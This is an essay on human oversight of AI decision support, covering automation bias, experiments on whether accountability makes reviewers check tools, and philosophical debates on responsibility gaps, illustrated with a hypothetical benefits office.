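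The best evidence they and others offer concerns people who are still learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were not significantly faster on average, and they ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, which are the skills a reviewer of AI-written code needs. The experiments do not show that experts lose skills they already have. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on workers' own accounts and on research into other kinds of automation.

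Long experience does not reliably protect people from a tool's errors either. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their junior colleagues, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Experienced workers may have had plenty of practice without the tool or very little. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had made decisions without a score before they started using one, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would be as good at resisting wrong scores.

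The same concern applies to the benefits office. A reviewer who joined before the tool was introduced has searched ordinary files for overpayments and knows what one looks like, but a reviewer who joined afterwards has seen only the 300 files on each month's list. She can learn to reject false matches, but she can't learn what the tool overlooks because she never sees the files it fails to list. Her record might look excellent for years, because nobody would count the overpayments it missed.

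### Mistakes about the purpose

Like the comparisons of formulas with experts, nearly all of these studies score people against an answer the researchers already have or can establish later, so they test only whether people do things right. Skitka's students could not question whether they should be pressing buttons, and researchers chose the outcome that determined whether a judge's override counted as a success.

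The child welfare study comes closest to an exception. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool estimated only one of the things that mattered. Staff could believe a high score and still decide against an investigation, for instance because someone had recently visited the family. They probably departed from some scores because of what they thought an investigation would achieve. The records don't distinguish these cases from those where staff thought the score was wrong, and nobody asked staff whether the county was trying to predict the right thing.

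This limitation matters more as AI takes on open-ended work. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a long text or a piece of software often has no single correct version to check it against. A reviewer then has to ask what the work is for. At the company that doubled its pull requests, reviewers might approve a well-written feature that no customer wanted, and neither the merge count nor the number of reversals would show that it was unwanted. At that company, He and colleagues found that the additional changes included proportionally more features and bug fixes, some evidence that developers did not pad the count with trivial work, but they had no measure of what the features were worth.

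People may also notice a bad purpose less readily than a wrong answer. The student who ignored the monitoring aid could see a gauge that contradicted it. In the office with the revenue target, nothing in the file contradicts a demand for a debt that the office may lawfully collect but could forgive. A reviewer's objection has to come from her own sense of what the office is for or from talking to the family.

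Researchers could test this by giving experienced reviewers the same 300 cases, telling half of them to correct overpayments fairly and the other half to recover as much money as possible, and letting both groups write to the head of the office. They could then count how many of the 120 false matches each group caught, and how many reviewers objected to collecting the 50 debts that the law allows the office to forgive. Köbis and colleagues found that many people refused to cheat on someone else's instructions, which suggests that some reviewers would object. But the problem here is harder to recognise than cheating, because a lawful demand for money that a family really was overpaid looks like ordinary work.

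## Whether holding people accountable makes them check

The students in Skitka's flight simulations followed more of the monitoring aid's wrong instructions when they felt it had relieved them of responsibility. An employer could try to restore that sense of responsibility by telling people, before they start, that they will have to explain what they did. This costs almost nothing, and experiments suggest it can work, though the result depends on what people have to answer for and to whom.

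### Answering for speed or for accuracy

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this remedy in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students again flew simulated flights with an aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong instructions. The researchers varied what each group was accountable for. According to Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), accountable students had to justify both their strategies and their results. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their responses made fewer omission and commission errors than students accountable for nothing. Accountability for response time or steering did not reduce the errors.

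A student who expects questions about steering has a reason to watch the steering, but no new reason to compare the aid's instructions with the gauges. Likewise, a benefits office manager who counts letters per day already holds reviewers accountable for speed, and they will probably check less as a result. The targets that UnitedHealth reportedly set for nH Predict staff went further, holding them accountable for how closely they agreed with the tool.

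Accountability also differs from an instruction to check. In the NASA study of pilots and co-pilots, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. A third group also had to verify everything, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Only the lesson about errors made a statistically significant difference. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no effect, and none of these measures reduced omission errors.

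This modestly supports the AI Act's emphasis on awareness of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier criticised. But even the students who knew about the bias followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. A manual that orders reviewers to check every file is probably less effective than intended if nobody follows it up.

### Pilots who already felt accountable

Professional pilots responded differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on computer screens, fly scenarios in which the automation failed. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

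Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and they are on board if the aircraft crashes, so asking them to account for a simulated flight may add very little. Students start with much less at stake. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier paper from the same research programme, likewise describes participants who "perceived themselves as accountable". People's beliefs about their accountability may matter more than the instructions they are given.

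The pilots' result doesn't show that an employer can create this belief. The researchers didn't assign pilots to feel accountable, and found the connection only when they looked back through the results. Careful people may both check more and feel more accountable. Pilots may also report feeling accountable because they have just checked everything.

Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" signs of a problem that they would have expected to see but that weren't there. A reviewer could similarly say, in good faith, that she had looked at a payslip she never opened. If the benefits office wants to know what she checked, it should compare her account with the record of which documents she opened.

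### Two smaller experiments

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. An automated aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers made some of the students accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but among accountable students this difference disappeared. Each combination of reliability and accountability had only about thirteen students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The less reliable aid was also wrong four times in ten, which gave students many chances to catch its errors. Accountability may help less when a tool fails once in a hundred cases and a careful person can check for weeks without finding an error.

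In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a 2019 master's thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins found only two earlier experiments of this kind, the one from 2000 and Shah and Bliss's. Wilkins noted that in both, a researcher was present as an authority figure, whereas most employees do not have a manager standing behind them. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data.

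The two groups differed in how much they shared, and in the separate scores of the player and the automated partner, but not significantly in the combined score. People expecting an interview also did not report feeling significantly better prepared to justify themselves. The prospect of an interview therefore changed what people did without clearly improving the partnership's performance. The comparison also exaggerates the contrast found in ordinary work, since few employees believe that no one is keeping a record. Wilkins adds that the experiments are too short to show how long the effect of being held accountable lasts. This is a serious gap for an office that uses a tool for years.

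### An audience with unknown views

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, psychologists who reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999, offer an explanation for such mixed results. People who must justify themselves look for the easiest justification that will satisfy the person asking. The easiest course is to agree if they know what that person thinks, or to defend what they did if they have already decided. They think hard and self-critically mainly when they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know, because they then have to anticipate objections from several directions. It also helps if that person is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how they reached the decision.

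Lerner (2003), again with Tetlock, developed this into a framework for predicting when accountability reduces a bias, has no effect or makes it worse. Wilkins describes a 1983 experiment in which Tetlock found that accountable people gave less weight to whatever information they received first. This benefit is especially relevant to decision support because the first thing a reviewer sees in a file is often the tool's score. Cummings compares reliance on first impressions to automation bias.

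The condition about unknown views is hard to meet in practice because, as Wilkins points out, most people know their audience, such as their manager or the voters. Managers who have to defend a decision to outsiders face the same difficulty. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla write in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that greater accountability often brings more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating what a third party would prefer can lead to worse ones. An office can at least avoid making the preference obvious. If the reviewer is questioned by someone from another team who does not reveal whether they agree with the tool, she can't protect herself just by agreeing with it.

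### Process and outcome

Employers can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for whether it turned out well (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, reports that much of the experimental research favours process accountability, but it also points to blind spots in that research. People who will be judged only on the outcome may become anxious and defensive, particularly if luck plays a large part. For example, a released defendant may commit a crime even if the decision to release them was a good one.

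But in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, forecasters held accountable for their results became more accurate than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. One likely reason is that forecasters found out whether they had been right, so those accountable for results could learn which habits worked. Accountability for method was better at getting people to share useful knowledge.

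The benefits office gets much poorer feedback, because families who owe nothing may still pay, and nobody complains when the reviewer wrongly drops a household from the list. Before the office could judge her by outcomes, it would need to work out the right answers for a sample of files. Until then, it has better grounds for judging her by what she read and considered. But process accountability can become a checklist. A box marked "payslip reviewed" takes a second to tick, so the questions have to be about the particular file.

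### When agreeing with the tool is the safest choice

Accountability can discourage checking if people get more blame for overriding a tool than for following it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability q that the tool has wrongly listed a household. Let B_O be the blame she expects if she overrides the tool and is mistaken, and B_F the blame if she follows the tool and is mistaken. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will override when

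q > B_O / (B_O + B_F)

This is the threshold rule that the office could use for sending letters, except that it weighs the consequences for the reviewer instead of the household. If her supervisor queries every override and accepts "the system listed them" as an excuse for any wrong letter, B_O might be 10 and B_F only 2. She would then follow the tool unless she was at least 83 per cent sure it was wrong, so she would send the letter even if she were 70 per cent sure that the family owed nothing.

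Stricter accountability does not necessarily change this. If the office doubles both penalties, to 20 and 4, the threshold stays at 83 per cent. Heavier penalties may make her read more carefully, but she will still follow the tool when she remains unsure. The office has to penalise the two kinds of mistake equally, or in proportion to the harm each does to other people.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of this sort of incentive among judges in Kentucky. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must deposit money to leave jail before trial. Judges already received an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money from anyone whose risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation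 gave judges no new information about the defendant. If they used the algorithm only for information, their decisions should not have changed.

Albright compared judges' decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases with those in high-risk cases, before and after the policy, and found that lenient decisions rose by 50 per cent. Some of this increase occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright used the shift in bail decisions at the boundary between low and moderate risk to estimate that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among cases close to the boundary between moderate and high risk.

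Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. The rate of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too, even though judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that these people were low risk.

Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging for the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) called this "reputational cover". The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because nobody measured how much blame judges expected or received. Some judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted and thought it their duty to comply.

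Cover from blame isn't always harmful. A judge who fears headlines about a released defendant may detain people who pose little danger, and a lenient recommendation can offset that fear. But a recommendation to detain could protect a judge in the same way. Albright notes that one estimate of risk can lead to many different recommendations. Whoever writes the recommendation therefore chooses a goal, and the cover makes it easier for judges to adopt that goal without examining it. The recommendation also helped some defendants more than others. According to Albright's slides on the research, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

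Elections test what happens when judges can easily guess what their audience thinks. Voters are more likely to notice a crime by someone a judge released than a harmless person kept in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants before trial hardly changed, so the public seems to have gained little from the extra detentions. The judges followed the algorithm more often when they were more accountable, which is the opposite of what most people who call for accountability want.

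### Deciding before the tool does

Designers can also try to make people think by changing the tool. A popular approach is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the tool's. Researchers call this a form of "cognitive forcing" because it compels reviewers to consider the case themselves.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an influential early test, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals more nutritious with an AI's suggestions. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than showing them the suggestion with an explanation did. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. The participants were not professionals, and choosing a healthier ingredient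 is very different from diagnosing a patient.

A trial published in November 2026 was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. All of them had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate in earlier testing. The researchers edited the recommendations so that the AI was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

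Participants' accuracy fell along with the AI's, from 81 per cent in the first set to 58 per cent in the last. Deciding first did not help overall. In the last set, where every recommendation was wrong, people who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, while those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 per cent of the time. The gap is slightly more than one recording in ten and individual scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but better evidence against relying on it as a safeguard.

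The group that decided first also shows how people can form their own view and then give it up. Their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the 40 recordings, but they became less confident in those answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when the AI kept disagreeing with them, participants doubted themselves before they doubted a system advertised as 96 per cent accurate. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

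The trial has several limits:

- Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were medical students in their final year, and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience made no difference to the results.
- The AI's decline was unusually fast and always happened in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have influenced the results.
- In the last set of ten, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings. The researchers meant this as an extra warning that something was wrong, but it makes it hard to say what caused the low scores.
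- Participants heard isolated recordings, without a patient to examine or other information to consult.

The researchers also collected the answers anonymously, so nobody had to explain a wrong diagnosis to a colleague. The trial therefore shows that deciding first is not enough by itself, but not whether it would work for doctors who expect someone to ask why they changed a correct answer.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. A person with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person would alone. When the AI was good, their participants did no better than the AI alone, and when it was bad, they did worse than people working without it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the accountability, because an organisation that monitors thousands of results can notice a tool getting worse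 when a doctor with ten recordings cannot.

When a doctor decides first, the decision can also influence the AI. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, an essay by the physician Bihorac (2026), describes further results from the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors gave their diagnoses either before or after a language model did. The doctors' reasoning scores averaged 82 per cent when they went first and 85 per cent when the model did, but the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the model listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it had seen the doctor's list, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. A doctor could mistake this repetition for an independent second opinion. Bihorac would have the doctor and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's, and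 then examine what happens when they disagree.

Software may be more useful when it asks people questions than when it gives them an early answer. Bihorac reports a study of fourth-year medical students in China, some of whom worked with an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after losing access to the tools, 24.6 per cent of this group correctly diagnosed a difficult case, compared with 14.4 per cent of students who could ask an AI for answers from the start and 9 per cent of those who had worked without AI. The study measured learning, used a single case, and analysed only 389 of the 496 students who began it. Still, explaining one's reasoning to a program that has not revealed an answer resembles answering to Lerner and Tetlock's audience whose views are unknown, and the approach would be worth trying with experienced reviewers.

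### Explanations that people can check

Another remedy is to have the tool explain its output. Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 clinicians in the United States assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI had used recovered little of that loss. A doctor who sees the highlighted areas still has to work out whether the AI's conclusion follows from them.

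Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that explanations help mainly when using them takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a meaningful incentive to scrutinise the output. In the benefits office, a paragraph about how the model weighs 200 variables would fail the first condition. The line "counted the December payment of 1,500 euros as monthly wages", with a link to the payslip, would meet it, because the reviewer could spot the misread bonus in seconds.

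The second condition links accountability to the design of the tool. The reviewer will open the payslip more often if someone may ask her about it, and she will be better able to answer if it is one click away. If the office improves only the screen, she has little reason to look, but questioning her without improving it makes her answer for checks she has no time to do.

### What to ask, and whom

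Taken together, the evidence favours telling reviewers in advance that someone will ask how they reached particular decisions, and asking about confirmations as often as overrides. In the benefits office, a colleague from another team could pick ten of the reviewer's files at random each month. The colleague would work through each file without seeing the tool's score and then, before revealing their own conclusion, ask her to explain what she had looked at. At twenty minutes a file, this would take a little over three hours, plus the conversation. The colleague should choose only from files she had time to review, so that she isn't held responsible for how many she was given.

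No experiment has tested this whole arrangement in a working office, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. The evidence for asking about accuracy comes from students in a simulator, and the evidence for an unknown audience comes mostly from research without automation. The danger of questioning only overrides follows from an argument about incentives, which the Kentucky results support indirectly. An office could run the monthly questions for a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and compare how many errors each half catches. Continuing for at least a year would show whether the effect wears off.

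None of these studies held people accountable for the goal as well as for accuracy. Researchers decided what the students should be accountable for, and nobody in the research on Kentucky asked the designers of the recommendation to defend the cutoff they had chosen. The 2000 experiment suggests that people attend to whatever they will have to answer for. If so, accountability for accuracy alone might even distract a reviewer from whether an accurate demand is fair.

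Lerner and Tetlock's theory suggests how to hold the head of the office accountable for the revenue target, although nobody has tested it for this purpose. A head who answers only to a finance minister knows which answer will please the minister and has no need to think further. Cummings adds that a computer system can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the harm they cause, and the head may never meet a family that receives a letter. A panel that includes claimants and their advisers, as well as the minister, would ask questions that are much harder to predict. It would also have to ask them before the head adopts the target, because someone who has already promised the money will mostly look for reasons to defend the promise.

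## Who is responsible when an AI-supported decision goes wrong

Better accountability arrangements would prevent some wrong letters, but not all. Suppose the benefits office demands 1,500 euros from a family that owes nothing, because the tool read a bonus as a monthly wage and the reviewer confirmed the name. The reviewer may feel guilty, or feel that the tool made the decision. A neighbour who hears the story may blame her, the supplier or the city. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could control and know, not on her feelings or the neighbour's opinion. Psychologists have measured how responsible people feel and whom they blame, while philosophers mostly argue about who is actually responsible, and whether anyone is.

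### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. The argument has five premises:

1. Holding someone responsible is fair only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the manual passes control to the operator. A person who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
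3. A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned that a programmer could read and correct. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors in order to improve.
4. Human supervision can't make up for this if the machine has better information than its supervisor, works too fast, or would cost too much to supervise.
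5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

More and more harm will therefore occur without anyone having had enough control to deserve the blame. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but could not have predicted this wait.

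The third premise is the most doubtful, because it assumes that people who cannot predict a particular error have no control over it. Matthias considers the objection that manufacturers know how often their machines fail, and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for harm that they could foresee only as a rate. A haulage company that sends out a hundred lorries with worn brakes is responsible for a crash even if it couldn't know which lorry would crash. If the head of the benefits office knows that four in ten names on the list are wrong, the head can foresee about 120 wrong letters a month unless someone checks, but not which families will receive them.

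Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning while in use, but suppliers of decision support often train a model and then leave it unchanged until the next update. A city can therefore test the version it will use and estimate its error rate beforehand, even though the model may still be impossible to interpret.

### When a person formally decides

Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. In a footnote, Matthias considers the "trivial solution" of having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects it because the program is intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. In decision support an expert is present, so the responsibility gap might seem to close.

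Whether it does depends on the fourth premise. A reviewer who has the payslip and the time to read it can supervise the tool. If she sees only a name and a score, the tool has the informational advantage that Matthias describes, and her signature adds no more control than a fully automatic system would have. If she has six minutes per file, supervision is impossible "for economic reasons", as Matthias puts it.

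However, economic impossibility usually results from somebody's choice. Here the city chose both the length of the list and the hours of review. The fifth premise may be true of the control system in a nuclear power plant, but a city can manage without a list of exactly 300 names. When the reviewer lacks control because her managers withheld it, responsibility moves to them.

*The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) adopts a common definition of a responsibility gap from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap occurs when something that can act but can't be responsible does X, no one else is fully responsible for X, and a normal person who had done X would have been. By this definition, a gap could never arise in decision support, because a person does X, however little control that person had. It would be more useful to ask what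 determined the outcome, as the EU court did with SCHUFA's credit scores.

Decision support would leave a real gap in responsibility only if the supplier had tested the tool properly, the managers had allowed enough time for review, the reviewer had read everything in the file, and the letter was still wrong. That combination would be unusual, and even then people could disagree about whether it was a gap in responsibility or just an accident.

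### Whether ordinary blame is enough

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates any responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma: either people can trace the harm to a responsible human, or they were mistaken to demand that somebody be responsible. In both cases there is no gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly conclude that such harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the real problem is a machine that imposes more risk than is morally acceptable.

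The first half of the dilemma applies to most cases where decision support has done serious damage. Someone can be negligent without having predicted a particular error. A head of office who adopts a tool without testing it is negligent even if no one could have guessed which family would suffer. Responsibilities that come with a role are similar. A supplier whose job includes checking how the software reads payslips has failed in that job if nobody checked. Robodebt did not use machine learning, and several people had warned that its method was wrong.

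Ferreira points out in *Inscrutable processes* that human choices remain traceable even when a tool does learn. Perhaps no one is the author of a particular output, but people decided which data to train the tool on, which criteria to set for it and what part it should play in the decision. Both the tool's makers and their clients can answer for those choices. Ferreira also argues that following advice one can't explain is often reasonable, as when a patient follows a doctor's orders. This defence works only if the process serves an end worth having. The staff of the revenue-driven office can't rely on it, because their office's end is in dispute.

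The second half of the dilemma is harder to accept. Telling a family that its demand for an answer is mistaken sounds reasonable after a lightning strike, but less so after a letter sent on behalf of a city. Tracing blame back to an earlier choice may also leave some of the harm unaccounted for. Mainz and colleagues compare it with blaming a drunk driver, who had lost control of the car by the time of the crash but had earlier chosen to drink. The comparison works because drinking before driving is seriously reckless. If the head of the office was only slightly careless in testing the tool, full blame for hundreds of wrong demands seems too much, but slight blame seems too little for what happened to the families. But this mismatch between fault and harm also occurs in ordinary accidents, where a moment's carelessness can kill someone or do no harm.

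Other philosophers accept that gaps exist but deny that they matter. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, attributes this view to Peter Königs and rejects it, arguing that a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes no sense. The disagreement is partly about the word "gap". *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones. A family can get its money back, and a supplier can correct the tool, even if no one has settled whether anyone is to blame. Repayment and correction are more urgent than that question, and an office can arrange for both in advance.

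A more radical reply is that the machine is to blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends a version of this view, and Danaher reports a proposal by Christian List to treat some AI systems like companies, which can be responsible as groups. Whatever its philosophical merits, an organisation that wants to avoid questions would welcome the idea. A payroll-matching tool cannot refund money or change its policy, as the city can.

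### Answering without being at fault

When nobody is at fault, someone may still owe a victim's family an explanation. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* builds on an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but most people would be appalled if he shrugged and said that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is answerable to the parents and owes them an account of what happened, an assurance that he had taken care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

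Under what Kiener calls "strict moral answerability", people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they fully met that duty. Like strict liability, this doesn't require fault, but the person owes an answer, and showing that they took proper care protects them from blame. By this standard, AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people helped cause the harm and had a duty to guard against it.

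In the benefits office example, the supplier, the head and the reviewer would all owe the family an answer, because guarding against false demands is part of each one's job. The clerk who posted the envelope also helped to cause the harm, but would not owe them one because the clerk had no duty to check the debt. The test improves on the usual complaint about many hands because it excludes people whose involvement was only mechanical.

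Kiener acknowledges that abundance has drawbacks. The family could receive three sincere explanations and still not get its money back, or each of the three could assume that another will write. An office would have to decide beforehand who answers first. Kiener offers the idea as the best explanation of how people judge the lorry driver, but doesn't claim to have proved it. Someone who thinks the driver owes the parents only kindness will not accept that he is responsible for anything.

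Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, makes the related claim that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they don't deserve blame for the harm those systems cause. In an earlier article, *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes three meanings of "taking responsibility": accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. An engineer who never had reason to suspect the bonus problem would be wrong to accept fault for it, but can assume an obligation to correct the software and then do so. Public apologies often confuse these meanings. For example, a chief executive who says "I take full responsibility" and then changes nothing has accepted fault in words but assumed no obligations.

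Both ideas fit the view that organisations and designers should answer for errors, because they remove a common excuse. A supplier that proves an error was unforeseeable still has to answer for it. Both ideas also let the reviewer do more than admit or deny fault. She can explain what her screen showed, which may be the most useful information anyone has for preventing another wrong letter.

### Decisions that express nobody's values

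Most of this debate began with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and is about whom to blame for an error. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues that decision support raises a different problem, which can occur even when nothing has gone wrong. A decision normally reflects the values of the person who makes it, so a lenient judge makes lenient decisions. Zeiser calls this connection "attributability" and distinguishes it from being open to blame and from being able to justify what one did.

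Zeiser's example is Susan, who recruits staff for a large company. On her own, she would look for a good work ethic but be wary of workaholics, and would sometimes put team spirit ahead of diversity. To save time, she uses a tool that ranks the applicants. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or accounts for the company's commitment to gender balance. If she follows the ranking, the choice reflects values that she has never endorsed. Even if she would have made the same choice herself, Zeiser thinks that this coincidence is not enough to make the decision hers.

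A person can formally make a decision without choosing the goal it serves. The benefits office's tool ranks households by how likely they are to have been overpaid. A reviewer who works down the list spends her time on the most likely overpayments and may never reach the families who would suffer most from a mistaken demand for repayment. The ranking sets a priority for her time, and she may not have noticed that she could accept or reject it.

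Zeiser proposes that users should be able to see and endorse the values built into a tool, or adjust them, or else use tools that only describe the facts and leave the value judgments to them. But Zeiser also argues that even descriptive information can shape a decision in ways the user hasn't endorsed.

The argument is stronger for a company's recruiter than for a public official. Citizens do not want their benefits to depend on how lenient the reviewer is, and a good official often applies rules she would not have written. In public offices, the values in the tool should come from the council, and the test should be whether the council endorsed them knowingly. With that change, Zeiser's idea supports the view that people must choose the ends themselves. It also shows why a signature on each case is poor evidence that they have done so.

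### Whether some gaps are good

Danaher thinks people are too quick to assume that someone should always be responsible. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option means sacrificing something morally important and no amount of thought removes the conflict. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors with too few ventilators had to choose between patients. A doctor in that position can do everything right and still feel guilty for years.

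According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They may persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, which is comforting but false. They may take responsibility for it, which builds character but exposes them to guilt and unfair blame. Or they may leave it to someone else, who then carries the burden. Leaving it to a machine reduces that burden because, as far as anyone can tell from present systems, machines don't suffer. But people get the full relief only if they also don't trace the choice back to whoever delegated it.

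Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose their own moral skills. Organisations should discuss openly whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it. Otherwise, any of them could use the argument to shift responsibility for its own decisions onto a system. Social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm without requiring proof of fault.

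The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not reduce responsibility for it. Managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate is separate from the tragic choice and may be entirely justified, and that nobody should have to bear the blame for a tragic choice. But if nobody should, a committee that thinks hard about who gets a ventilator deserves no blame either, and the obvious remedy is to stop blaming committees. Danaher replies, in effect, that people find it very hard to stop blaming and that machines might help them stop.

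Few decisions in a benefits office are tragic in this sense. Whether a family was overpaid is a question of fact. Choosing which debts to forgive from a fund that can't cover them all comes closer. The revenue target isn't tragic, because the head could drop it. Treating a hard choice as too tragic to examine is also risky. When the hospital ranked patients for extra care, much of the unfairness came from a poor proxy that the tool's makers could replace, even though the shortage of places resembles Danaher's cases.

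Mainz and colleagues go further than Danaher, with an example much like the benefits office. A government must decide who is eligible for a payment to people of modest means. It can use officials or an AI system that decides by itself, and both make the same number and kinds of mistakes. Most people would prefer the officials, so that someone is responsible. Mainz and colleagues see one reason to prefer the AI system, since being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer.

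Wronging someone is bad for the wrongdoer, partly because of what follows, such as guilt or losing a job. Some argue that it is also bad for her in itself. Suppose your daughter Anna and another woman, Dora, are in hospital with the same injuries after a fight. One attacked the other, who defended herself, and nobody will ever find out which was which. You would still hope that Anna was not the attacker. If they are right, an official's life goes worse when she wrongs a claimant, even if no one discovers it, and automating the decision would spare her that harm.

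Automation also deprives officials of the good of deciding rightly, but Mainz and colleagues think that avoiding wrongdoing usually matters more. They accept that replacing officials for their own good is paternalistic and that this may be a reason against it, but the officials would still benefit from avoiding wrongdoing.

Their argument depends largely on what counts as wrongdoing. They imagine a recruiter who rejects an applicant out of racial prejudice to show that a wrong decision outweighs a right one. Most mistakes in a benefits office are different. A reviewer who reads a file carefully but misjudges it hasn't wronged anyone in the way Anna's parent fears, so automation would spare her little. The argument works best for offices with careless or prejudiced staff, and there the claimants deserve protection more than the staff do.

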